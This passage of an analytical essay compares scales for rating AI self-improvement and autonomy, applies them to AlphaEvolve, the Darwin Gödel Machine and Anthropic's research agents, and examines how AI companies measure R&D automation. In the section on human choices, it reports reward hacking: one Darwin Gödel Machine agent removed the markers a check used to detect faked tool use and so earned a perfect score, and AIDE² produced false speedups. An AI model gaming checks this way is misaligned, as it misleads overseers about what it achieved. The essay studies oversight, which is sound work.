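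These three scales would classify the same change differently. Suppose the bug-fixing agent decides that preventing bugs matters more than fixing them, and starts working on prevention. This is the sort of change that separates L5 from L4 under the *ZGCM-1* rubric. It needn't change the system's level on Duan and colleagues' ladder, because the level depends on control over the improvement process. On Tan's scale, it would break the condition that humans own the purpose, so the system would no longer be AI-native, however well it worked.

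Some developers define levels for their own products. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *ARYA*, describe a platform from the company ARYA Labs with six levels of autonomy, A1 to A6, and a "Safety Kernel" that governs every operation. To improve itself, the platform repeatedly generates candidate changes, predicts their effects with a simulation, checks them with formal proofs and tests in isolation, and applies them gradually. Another component learns which kinds of change tend to succeed, so the platform also adjusts part of its own improvement process. Dobrin and Chmiel maintain that no component, including the one that makes the improvements, can switch off or get around the kernel.

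Keeping one limit fixed while autonomy rises is sensible, and the other scales could do the same. But Dobrin and Chmiel are the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, and the claim that nothing can get around the kernel is a strong one. Nobody else has much reason to believe it until outsiders have attacked the kernel.

Regulators might want levels that come with duties attached. 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, proposes such a scheme:

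| Level | What the AI does | What the rules would require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research and development | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed objective | Isolated operation and logs |
| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and modifies structures | Limits on resources and compulsory outside tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research and development | A special licence and continuous audits |
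| 5 | Complete recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development, and joint international assessment of every experiment |

Four "gates" accompany the levels and limit what the AI may modify, which resources it can use, how far it can evaluate itself and what gets deployed. The evaluation gate divides up the steps of the loop so that no single system completes all of them. The deployment gate requires human approval for every major change.

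The invented loop would be Level 2 if editing prompts and tools counts as optimising, and Level 3 if it counts as modifying a structure. That judgement would decide whether the team needed outside tests. Deciding what counts as "most" of research and development, at Level 4, is no easier. The gates look more usable than the levels, because an inspector can more easily check whether a human approved a deployment than measure what share of the research an AI did.

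### Grading the change instead of the human

The earliest writing on self-improvement barely covered the human role because it described a machine working alone. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* traces the modern definition to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in the 2000s reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" for changes that expand a system's capacity to improve. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from the same decade, is the strictest version. It could rewrite any part of its own code if it first proved that the rewrite would be beneficial. The design specifies precisely what may change and on what evidence, but doesn't define a role for people.

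*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Roman Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes between software that modifies itself, software that improves itself, and software that improves itself recursively. A computer virus that rewrites its code to avoid detection, for example, modifies itself without getting better at anything else. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger sorted self-improvement by the part of the system that changes, such as its hardware, what it has learned, its code or its goals.

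A change to a system's goals doesn't by itself put the system at the top of a human-role scale, because the level depends on who made the change. Replacing the 100 old bugs with 100 new ones changes the loop's objective. If the team replaces them, the humans are as much in charge as before, but if the agent does, they have lost some control. Turchin and Denkenberger's categories would group both cases together.

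Recent schemes of this kind put more emphasis on whether a change lasts. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes local improvement, persistent adaptation and recursive development. An agent that corrects a mistake before submitting its answer has improved locally, but nothing carries over to later tasks. If it saves a note that helps with later bugs, it has adapted persistently. If it changes the rule for which notes to save, that counts as recursive development, because the rule is part of the procedure behind future updates. Many current systems adapt persistently but do not necessarily change their update procedures. According to the paper, a bad change can already spread in such systems by selection and inheritance.

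*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) grades self-improving robots from L0 to L5. A robot's level depends on what changes, what counts as a task and how far the gain extends beyond that task. To classify what changes, the scale separates the parts that carry out tasks from those that only produce or judge improvements. The code that scores a robot during training belongs to the second group, because the robot doesn't use it while working. A "meta-level" update must change the improvement mechanism itself, such as its objective, curriculum or selection criterion, and keep that change for later rounds. Running the existing mechanism doesn't count as changing it, however many updates it produces.

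By this test, the bug-fixing loop's rule for keeping variants belongs to the improvement mechanism, and it stays the same through twenty rounds. The scaffold is harder to classify because it both fixes bugs and writes the next edits, whereas a robot's arm controller and its training code are usually separate programs.

A robot's level depends partly on how far its gains extend, so researchers need suitable tests to assign a level. *Who Improves the Robot?* reviewed the evaluations of seven existing systems and found that five did not establish improvement across tasks. In four cases, the researchers had improved and tested the robot on the same task. Human-role scales don't have this problem, since a company can usually find out who approved a release without running an experiment.

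*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes how such an experiment would work and separates two links. In the first, R1, knowledge from earlier repairs helps the improver produce better procedures. In the second, R2, the improved improver also gets better at revising itself. To test for R1, researchers keep the same improver but withhold the knowledge, and see whether the results get worse. Withholding the knowledge is simple if it is in a file of notes, but much harder if training has spread it through the model's weights. To test for R2, researchers can freeze the original improver, roughly as Zhang and colleagues did with the Darwin Gödel Machine, although that comparison doesn't show which piece of knowledge produced a gain.

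The same paper sorts evidence of recursion into three grades. In the lowest, a system has only machinery that could change its improver. In the middle grade, it has results that fit recursion but lack a control. In the highest, it has a controlled result, with matched starting systems and budgets. It would be useful to sort the 29 papers that Duan and colleagues placed at Level 5 into these grades, and very few might reach the highest.

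The AAI scale measures the rate of improvement. It is inspired by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use, and runs from AAI-0 to AAI-4, with measurable conditions for each level. One of these conditions is a self-improvement coefficient, the growth in capability per unit of resources that the agent decides to spend. The scale comes with a proof that, under certain conditions, an AAI-3 agent will eventually reach AAI-5, a further level for superintelligence. A loop in which the team lead approves every round could have the same coefficient as one that nobody monitors.

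What changes and who decides can vary independently. If engineers redesign the entire improvement process by hand each month and an AI types up the code, the change is as deep as it can be, but the AI is only at Duan and colleagues' Level 1. A loop that adjusts the wording of one prompt for two years with nobody watching makes a shallow change with very little human involvement. The survey by Chen, Wang and Qu uses separate axes for what gets improved and how much of the improvement loop runs without humans. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes each method by nine design choices instead of assigning it a level. Nine choices are probably too many for a regulation or a headline, but two axes seem like the minimum.

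### The functions each scale covers

The scales that deal with the human role differ in which of the six functions they cover. None of the five below separates two levels solely by who has the right to deploy. Selection also mostly appears as part of a larger activity, such as verification or iteration.

| Function | Karmaker and colleagues | Duan and colleagues | Tan | *ZGCM-1* | 虎嗅网 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
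| Setting the objective | Automated near the top | Humans may keep it at Level 5 | Humans own the purpose at every grade | AI takes part at L5 | Fixed at Level 2 |
| Defining the search space | Not covered | Includes the improvement process at Level 5 | The basis of the grades | Humans set constraints at L4 | Includes structures from Level 3 |
| Proposing variants | Automated early | AI chooses the fixes from Level 2 | AI at every grade | AI works alone at L4 | AI forms hypotheses from Level 3 |
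| Evaluating variants | Automated early | Humans may protect it at Level 5 | Verification, required from S2 | Part of iterating alone at L4 | Outside tests from Level 3 |
| Selecting variants | Part of comparing models | No separate step | Part of verification | Human approval at L3 if consequential | No separate step |
| Deploying the result | Not covered | Humans may veto at Level 5 | Part of verification | Human approval at L3 if consequential | Human approval of major changes, through a separate gate |

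## Do the scales agree when applied to the same systems?

Scales that cover different functions could still give similar ratings if AI takes over those functions in much the same order in real systems. Three systems make a reasonable test because each improves something different. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, rewrites programs, including some that help train Google's models. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own agent code. The third, a group of AI agents at Anthropic, did alignment research, which aims to get AI models to behave as people intend.

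### AlphaEvolve: better code for Google's computers

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a general tool for improving programs. An engineer gives it a working program, marks the blocks of code that may change, and writes a function that runs the program and returns a score. Google's Gemini models propose edits to the marked blocks, and the engineer's function scores every new version. A database stores the results and supplies earlier programs as examples for the next round of edits. Its rules favour high scores but keep some variety so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

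One of AlphaEvolve's jobs was to speed up a kernel, a low-level routine that AI chips run repeatedly while training Gemini. The score was the kernel's running time on inputs of realistic sizes, and the engineers held back half of those inputs to check the result. AlphaEvolve's version was 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning work to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

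*Beyond Superintelligence*, a report from the technology publisher Techstrong, describes AlphaEvolve as "designing algorithms that ship back into Gemini". This leaves out the engineers who decided to use the algorithms. They preferred AlphaEvolve's short program to a neural network for the data-centre rule, partly because they could read the program and predict its behaviour.

The loop is recursive but slow. A faster kernel helps train the next Gemini, which can then propose better edits, and Novikov and colleagues say each cycle takes months.

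### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that edits itself

In *Darwin Godel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia call the proofs required by Schmidhuber's Gödel machine impractical and use tests instead. People therefore had to choose the tests. Outside researchers had written the main benchmark, SWE-bench, and Zhang's team decided which of its tasks to use. New agents first tried a few tasks, and only the promising agents went on to larger sets.

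The loop discards few agents. It archives every new one that runs and can still edit code, so the important choice is which archived agent to build on next.

The fixed rule for choosing which archived version to build on seems to have mattered a lot. The full system rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench. It reached about 39% when its editor never improved, and only about 23% at best when the loop always built on its latest version. These comparisons rest on a few expensive runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but they suggest that a rule written by people contributed at least as much as the agents' changes to their own editing.

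Whether deployment was automatic depends on what counts as deployment. Each chosen agent immediately and automatically became the basis for the next one in the loop, but nobody installed the winning agent as a product.

### The alignment researchers: agents that improve other models

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) reports that AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small models with publicly available weights. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

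"Well-characterized" is an important qualification because a failure is much easier to reduce once somebody has decided what counts as an instance of it and how to measure it. The small models also didn't do the research, so a less sycophantic model didn't help make the next improvement.

The ratings below assume that Anthropic divided the work between people and agents as it had in its experiment on weak supervisors. There, people supplied the problem and a scoring rubric, and agents designed the experiments. Several ratings would change if Anthropic had divided the work differently.

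| Function | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine | Alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | Engineer, by writing the score | Researchers, by choosing a benchmark | Humans (assumed) |
| Defining the search space | Engineer, by marking code | Researchers, who opened all the agent's code | Humans, with wide freedom for the agents (assumed) |
| Proposing variants | Gemini models | The archived agents | AI agents |
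| Evaluating variants | The engineer's function | Benchmark tests | Measures of the ten failures |
| Selecting variants | Database with fixed rules | Program with a fixed rule | AI agents (assumed) |
| Deploying the result | Google's engineers | Automatic inside the loop, no outside use | Humans (assumed) |

### The scores

| Scale | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine | Alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
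| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | L5 for the search, L4 with deployment | L5 | L5 |
| AI scientists (King) | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 or 4 |
| Recursive self-improvement (Duan and colleagues) | Level 2 for work on Gemini, otherwise none | Level 2, with part of Level 5 | Level 2 at most |
| Revision authority (Tan) | Weak-S2 | Weak-S2 | Weak-S3 or weak-S2 |

Only one of these twelve placements, AlphaEvolve's weak-S2, comes from the scale's author. The other eleven are inferences from the published definitions. Duan and colleagues may have rated some of these systems differently in their own classification of papers.

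#### User's role

An AlphaEvolve search is L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user only observes, because the engineer answers no questions while it runs. If the task is considered to be making Google's data centres more efficient, the rating falls to L4, where the user approves important actions, because people decided whether to install the rule the search found.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is L5 because Zhang and colleagues could watch or stop it but didn't approve its edits. The alignment research agents are also L5 if they ran their experiments without asking anyone. They would be L4 if a human had to approve each large training run, and L3 if they regularly asked which ideas seemed worth pursuing.

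#### AI scientists

AlphaEvolve fits Level 3 on King's scale because it runs many experiments and uses the results, while a person sets the question and the range of actions in advance. However, King's examples of Level 1 include "optimising a specified function", which is a fair description of AlphaEvolve. Level 3 still seems the better fit, since a Level 1 system does a single limited task while a person handles the rest of the research.

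The Darwin Gödel Machine is Level 3 for the same reasons. It can write any program as its next version, but the question it works on is always how to solve more benchmark tasks.

The alignment researchers are the hardest to place. If these agents only tried one training recipe after another and watched ten fixed scores, they were at Level 3. But if an agent designed a separate experiment to find out, say, why a model flatters some users more than others, King would count that as pursuing a subsidiary question, which belongs to Level 4.

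#### Recursive self-improvement

At Duan and colleagues' Level 2, an AI diagnoses its own weak spots and decides how to fix them. AlphaEvolve decides on the fixes but does only some of the diagnosis, since an engineer directed it to the slow kernel. Level 2 still fits it better than Level 1, because no human designed the upgrade.

The Darwin Gödel Machine does both parts. Like the invented bug-fixing agent, it also meets part of Level 5, because it edits the tools it uses to write later edits. But it controls only some of the improvement process, since it can't change how the loop tests agents or chooses parents.

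The alignment researchers decided how to fix failures that people had already identified in other models. They reach Level 2 on a generous reading of the scale, but no level on a strict one, because no system improved itself.

#### Revision authority

Tan grades AlphaEvolve as weak-S2 because people start its searches. He adds that a single result found this way, however impressive, gives the AI no standing authority to make further changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine gets the same grade for the same reason. It acts on its own only during the roughly 80 rounds of a run that a person has started.

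The alignment researchers' grade depends on what counts as the system. Tan treats a model's trained weights as a setting, since they can change while the code stays the same. Agents that only produced better weights would be weak-S3, while those that wrote a new training program for regular use would be weak-S2. A new method for reducing sycophancy could easily involve both better weights and a new training program.

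### Where the scales disagree

No two scales rank AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine in opposite orders. King's and Tan's scales place them at the same level, and the other two place the Darwin Gödel Machine at the same level or higher.

On Feng and colleagues' scale, AlphaEvolve is rated L4 and the Darwin Gödel Machine L5, although AlphaEvolve has had more effect on the world. The difference comes entirely from deployment. AlphaEvolve's results were useful enough for Google to install, and its rating is lower because people made that decision. Had the results stayed in a research paper, AlphaEvolve would also be L5.

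The two scales rank the Darwin Gödel Machine and the alignment researchers in opposite orders if the alignment researchers formed their own subsidiary questions. In that case, King's scale puts the alignment researchers at Level 4 and the Darwin Gödel Machine at Level 3, while Duan and colleagues' scale puts the Darwin Gödel Machine higher because it has part of Level 5. If the alignment researchers are only Level 3 on King's scale, the two systems tie there, and the scales differ without contradicting each other.

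On Duan and colleagues' scale, the difference comes from the search space. The Darwin Gödel Machine is allowed to edit the code that writes its next edits. If Zhang and colleagues had locked that code, the system would be an ordinary Level 2 on this scale, but its level on King's scale would be the same. Similarly, if the alignment researchers could rewrite their own tools and instructions and use the new ones in later experiments, they would meet part of the description of Duan and colleagues' Level 5. Their level on King's scale would stay the same because the research question and the human role in it would not have changed.

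A system called HyperAgents gives some idea of how much this difference matters in practice. Its developers made the part that writes the edits, the "meta agent", editable too. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* reports that when the task was to design rewards for training a four-legged robot, the system scored 0.372 if the meta agent could improve itself and 0.213 if it stayed fixed, with five runs of each. The developers also froze the meta agents of evolved agents and gave those agents a new task, grading answers to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They still produced an improvement of 0.630, while the original agent produced none. This is fairly good evidence that the system had become better at making improvements, though it comes from particular tasks and few runs.

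The developers then let an evolved agent run the outer loop, which people had designed in the other experiments. Over three runs, the final score was 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the human-designed version, a result the developers call inconclusive. But on Duan and colleagues' ladder, taking over the outer loop would bring the system much closer to a full Level 5, so a large rise in level can come with almost no change in performance.

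The three main results don't affect the ratings either. The Darwin Gödel Machine would have the same levels if its score had risen only from 20% to 25%. Lassiter and Bent note that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which for these systems would mainly measure something other than autonomy.

### Systems the definitions can't place

Whether Duan and colleagues' ladder applies to AlphaEvolve depends on the task. It applies when AlphaEvolve speeds up Gemini's training, because an AI is then improving the means of building AI. When AlphaEvolve improves how work is assigned to machines in a data centre, it is improving ordinary software, so the ladder doesn't apply, even though the engineer does the same things in both cases. Any rating of AlphaEvolve should therefore specify the task, just as a driving automation level is given for a particular design domain.

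Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge a similar problem with their survey's categories, which sort methods by what they improve. A single system that improves its answers, then its tests, then its research methods would fall into three separate categories, with no record that the three improvements were part of one development. AlphaEvolve already comes close to this, because it can evolve both programs and the instructions it gives to Gemini, which are part of its own improvement process. If those instructions are counted, AlphaEvolve also meets a small part of Level 5.

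Some systems also skip levels. On Duan and colleagues' ladder, the Darwin Gödel Machine has all of Level 2 and part of Level 5, but nothing from Levels 3 and 4. Reporting only Level 5 would exaggerate its autonomy, and reporting only Level 2 would omit the part of Level 5 it has, which is the most interesting thing about it. Listing levels separately is clearer than giving one number. *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, for example, places its own loop at the first three levels and says it doesn't claim the fifth.

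Tan's grades can't skip in this way, because authority over one level includes authority over those beneath it. An AI that writes a new program must also choose the program's first settings. But Tan himself says that his boundary between code and settings is a convention. The same threshold is a setting if it is stored in a configuration file and code if a programmer writes it into the program. This boundary is hard to apply to coding agents, because much of what controls them is written in plain English. If the Darwin Gödel Machine could edit only its prompts, and engineers stored those prompts in a separate file, it would be S3 at most. Moving the prompts into the program would raise it to S2 without giving the agent any new power.

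AlphaEvolve's data-centre work could meet Tan's requirement for a fallback without AI, because Google could return to the rule it used before. The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't meet it, because every archived agent uses a language model. A monitor that started new searches automatically therefore wouldn't be enough to raise the system to full S2.

*ZGCM-1* avoided some of these problems by rating tasks instead of systems. Operational tasks, such as running experiments and deployment, reached L4. Designing the model's architecture and designing its learning algorithms stayed at L2, and no contributor rated either design task above L3.

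### Human choices that papers leave out

All of these ratings depend on researchers' accounts of what worked, written after the research was finished. These accounts can easily leave out human decisions made between runs, which can matter more than anything a person does during a run.

Suppose the team with the bug-fixing loop starts it five times. The first run crashes. The second learns to skip slow tests, so the team rewrites the scoring rule. The third and fourth make little progress, and the team changes the instructions. The fifth goes from fixing 40 bugs to fixing 70, and the team publishes it as twenty rounds without human intervention. That description is accurate for the fifth run, but across the whole project people revised the objective, edited the starting agent and selected one run out of five.

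The omission affects the result as well as the level. If runs vary a lot by chance, the best of five will usually score higher than a typical run, so a reader who repeats the experiment once should expect a lower score. Reporting all five runs would fix this and take little effort.

Expensive runs make the problem worse. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, so researchers have a good reason to stop a disappointing run early and little money for repeats. People decide when to stop, and a 虎嗅网 review of self-improvement research lists the budget, along with the goals and tests, among the things they still control in current systems. The six functions don't list control of the budget separately, although a loop that could extend its own budget would be considerably more autonomous than one that couldn't.

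Ratings also seldom include the human work of dealing with cheating. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop their agents from pretending to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the check used to detect the pretense. The researchers discovered this by examining the agent's actions. This was part of evaluating variants, which the function table credits to benchmark tests.

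A similar thing happened with AIDE², a system from the startup Weco in which one agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code. The result beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years, but the system also produced false speedups along the way. 虎嗅网 concludes that hidden tests and private scoring prevent such cheating better than instructions not to cheat. Someone has to build those tests, often after an earlier failure has shown what they should check. A paper that describes only the final tests will make the loop look more independent than the project was.

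People also choose which problems to attempt. AlphaEvolve needs a problem whose solutions a program can score, so someone must first pick out a suitable one, such as a slow kernel rather than a vague complaint about reliability. Novikov and colleagues report that on more than 50 mathematics problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. A count like this is equally useful for engineering jobs because it shows how much the successes depend on human selection.

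The gaps are probably largest inside companies. Chen, Wang and Qu point out that outsiders can see industrial self-improvement only through what laboratories publish, which reveals least about the most advanced work. A company might publish an impressive run and omit the failures for ordinary commercial reasons, which would make its loops look more reliable than they are. The loops could also look less autonomous than they are if people did the least in the runs the company keeps private.

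Better records would settle many of the uncertain scores. King recommends that every scientific result have a machine-readable history that separates human from machine contributions, and that systems preserve negative results. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* recommends tracking versions of each component of a loop separately and identifying any search or evaluation process that stays fixed. The Rundown AI asks that anyone claiming recursive self-improvement report how long the work took, what it cost and how much human help the system needed.

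Even a short log would help in grading these systems. It could list every run researchers started, why each stopped, and every change a person made between runs to the score, the search space or the starting system. The alignment researchers' log would show whether people approved individual experiments, which distinguishes L4 from L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. It would also show who first asked each question, which distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4 on King's.

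## How is a level measured inside an AI company?

People who work at an AI company can see most of what published papers leave out, such as failed runs and the decisions staff made between runs. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. In September 2026 it published a measurement of its own research, using a rating scale that the research organisation Epoch AI had proposed three months earlier.

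### Epoch AI's task list and rating scale

Economists usually study automation by breaking jobs into tasks. For US jobs, they rely on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs, but its tasks are too broad for tracking AI research. The first task listed for computer and information research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list of tasks for AI research and development (R&D) alone.

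The list has over sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the research cycle. The fourth category, "Run", covers work such as operating training runs and serving finished models to the public. Its monitoring subcategory covers watching runs, catching problems as they emerge and correcting the run. Epoch's researchers split a task whenever they expected AI to take over its parts at very different times. They also divided tasks more finely where the work needs taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how AI will handle that kind of judgement.

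They then rated how far current AI automates each task. Anthropic later labelled the six ratings AL0 to AL5:

| Rating | What the AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| AL1, marginal | Helps occasionally with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | Works much as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives the work and reviews everything |
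| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

The lower ratings depend partly on how useful the AI is, which is a matter of capability. From AL3 upwards, ratings depend more on who directs the task. At AL4, the AI does most of the work, but the human still has the authority to approve the result. At AL5, little human approval remains.

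Epoch's researchers assigned their own ratings and call them quite subjective. They suggest that better ratings could use internal benchmarks, surveys of researchers or records of how staff use AI. Most of that material exists only inside AI companies.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's R&D is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic published it on 17 September, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

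The first measure is the R&D Automation Index. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built it:

1. Anthropic sampled what its staff were working on in July 2026, using internal work records, messages on Slack (a workplace chat service) and other documents. This produced about 15,000 tasks in model R&D.
2. It grouped the tasks into 542 nodes, which are broader and narrower kinds of work. Of these, 378 are at the finest level of detail.
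3. A research agent running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, investigated how staff do each kind of work and how much AI takes part.
4. A separate Claude model acted as the judge and assigned the automation levels.

Anthropic illustrates the levels with a broken data pipeline, the chain of programs that collects and prepares data. Under Epoch's definitions, the same repair could fall at three levels. At AL3, an engineer might ask Claude to search the logs. The engineer would then decide which of Claude's explanations was right, tell it what to change, and fit the new code into the pipeline. At AL4, the engineer would only report that the pipeline was broken. Claude would find and fix the cause, and the engineer would check the result before using it. At AL5, Claude would handle the fault from beginning to end, and the engineer might learn about it afterwards or not at all.

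All three repairs could end with identical code, so the judge needs evidence of how the work happened. Even with perfect records, some cases would be hard to grade. If the engineer asks Claude to fix the pipeline and then sends four corrections, that could be the close direction of AL3 or the course-correction of AL4. The definitions don't set a number of corrections that separates the two levels.

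In August 2026, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from under 1% in February. Over 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The lack of AL5 work fits the view of METR, an independent evaluator that studied Anthropic from August to October. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training.

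The headline *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) is accurate, but "leads" is a technical term here. Wheatley describes the move from collaborating to leading as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take AI research. Epoch's definition requires much less. Claude "leads" the pipeline repair if it finds and fixes the fault after a short request, even though a human decided that the company needed the pipeline and what to train on its data. A company could therefore have a high share of AL4 work even if its AI had never chosen a research direction.

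### How reliable are the ratings?

Anthropic compared the judge's ratings with ratings from its staff. The judge's ratings were the same as the staff's 59% of the time and within one level 97% of the time. Pairs of staff members gave the same rating only 35% of the time.

The 97% figure is weak support for the main result. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or AL4, which are adjacent levels, so a judge could confuse the two constantly and still be within one level. If the staff's ratings are spread roughly like the published ones, a judge that rated every task AL3 would be within one level of them at least 90% of the time, but its ratings would imply that Claude leads none of the work. A judge that rated every task AL4 would do about as well on the same test, and its ratings would imply that Claude leads all of it.

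The 26% depends on how accurately the judge separates AL3 from AL4, and even moderate errors could change it a lot. Suppose that 92 of 100 tasks belong at one of these two levels, and that the judge puts one in five of them at the wrong level. If only 13 tasks really belonged at AL4, the judge would correctly identify about 10 of them and mistakenly promote about 16 of the 79 AL3 tasks, for a total of 26 at AL4. The errors wouldn't cancel out, because many more tasks belong at AL3 than at AL4.

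The February figure is some evidence against errors on that scale. A judge that wrongly rated a fifth of AL3 tasks as AL4 should have put far more than 1% of tasks at AL4 in February. This assumes that Anthropic used the same judge for both months and that more than a very small share of work was at AL3 in February. So the rise is probably real, even if the 26% is imprecise. The rise may still exaggerate how much daily work changed. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest change in how staff gave instructions could have moved a large share of them into AL4.

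The disagreement among staff is harder to interpret. Some of it may reflect real differences in how they use Claude, since one engineer might hand it the whole repair while a colleague directs every step. Staff may also be poor judges of how much AI contributes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites research showing that it is difficult to get calibrated answers from similar surveys.

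Staff also agreed with each other less often than the published results would suggest. Those results put between 64% and 74% of the work at AL3. If two people each rated 65% of tasks AL3 at random, they would both choose AL3 for about 42% of tasks (0.65 × 0.65). Pairs of staff matched only 35% of the time, even counting matches at every level. Staff therefore probably spread their ratings more widely than the judge did, or the comparison used a different mix of tasks. In the first case, an index built from staff ratings could have a noticeably higher or lower share at AL4.

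The judge agreed with staff more often than staff agreed with each other, but this doesn't prove that it was more accurate. If half the staff would rate a task AL3, a quarter AL2 and a quarter AL4, two of them chosen at random would match 37.5% of the time, while a judge that always picked the most common rating would match a random staff member 50% of the time. Always picking the most common rating is enough to produce this pattern, though it may not explain a gap as large as Anthropic's. Other automated graders have agreed with people less often than people agree with each other. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* cites OpenAI's GDPval, a test of AI on professional tasks, where the gap between the automated grader and human experts was about five percentage points.

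It would be more useful to know how often staff agreed when the judge chose AL4. If staff chose AL4 or higher for nearly all of those tasks, the 26% would be much more convincing, regardless of how often they agreed with the judge on other levels.

The judge and the research agent are also versions of the model whose work they assess. This could bias the index in either direction, and agreement with Anthropic's staff can't rule out an error that the staff share. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the measurements, concludes that outside verification would need a common method and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model. Using another company's model seems fairly easy, since it could rate the same evidence in a controlled setting.

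Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures like these. Readers might still be unable to see what the evaluators relied on. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but it means outsiders have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking the evidence themselves.

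### Counting interventions, completed tasks and money

One measure in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, is how often humans intervene in tasks that agents complete successfully. Interventions leave a record, so a company can count them without asking anyone to choose between "collaborates" and "leads".

The count can still mislead, because it covers only successes. Suppose an agent completes 40 easy tasks without help and 20 moderate ones with three interventions each, an average of one intervention per success. A better agent then completes the same 60 tasks with the same help, plus 20 hard tasks that the first agent failed, with five interventions each. The average doubles to two, although the better agent needs no more help on any task that the first could complete. The average can also fall without any improvement in the agent if researchers begin to assign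 easier work.

Interventions also differ in size. Answering "yes" to a routine question and rejecting the agent's whole plan each count as one intervention. Fewer interventions may also mean that people have stopped checking, as the paid testers in Anthropic's permission experiment increasingly did. Counting interventions only in successful tasks reduces this problem, but only if the company can reliably tell which tasks succeeded.

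OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern definition combines a level of capability (a few days of skilled work) with a limit on autonomy (human direction), so it doesn't neatly match one of Epoch's ratings. Such a system could be at AL3 or AL4, depending on how closely the human directs it.

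OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from 18 November, groups its measures into the inputs, process and outputs of research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main result, which is that agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that take humans two to four hours. The rate varies widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeed 79% of the time at checking on training runs but fail 75% of the time at complex coding for inference, the process of running a trained model.

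OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% measure different things, so the higher figure doesn't mean that OpenAI is more automated. OpenAI's is the agents' success rate on tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to delegate. Anthropic's measures how staff and Claude divided the work in a sample of its R&D. A company whose researchers delegated only one task a week could have a completion rate of 100% and still do nearly all its research by hand.

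Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen numbered metrics and recommend using them together, because none of them tracks automation perfectly. Several don't require a company to rate autonomy, such as how researchers divide their time, how many researchers the company employs, and what share of its R&D spending goes to capital, such as computers, instead of people. OpenAI's November report already compares spending on agents with the cost of human labour, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents. Spending is easier to audit than autonomy, but a large bill could come from one agent working alone for a day or from a hundred agents that a researcher keeps restarting.

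Other metrics concern authority more directly. These include how much AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, what it has permission to do, how often it subverts controls, and how many of its mistakes slip past reviewers. Each measure can change for reasons that have little to do with autonomy:

| Measure | What it tracks | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | How staff and AI divide each kind of work | A different judge or task list |
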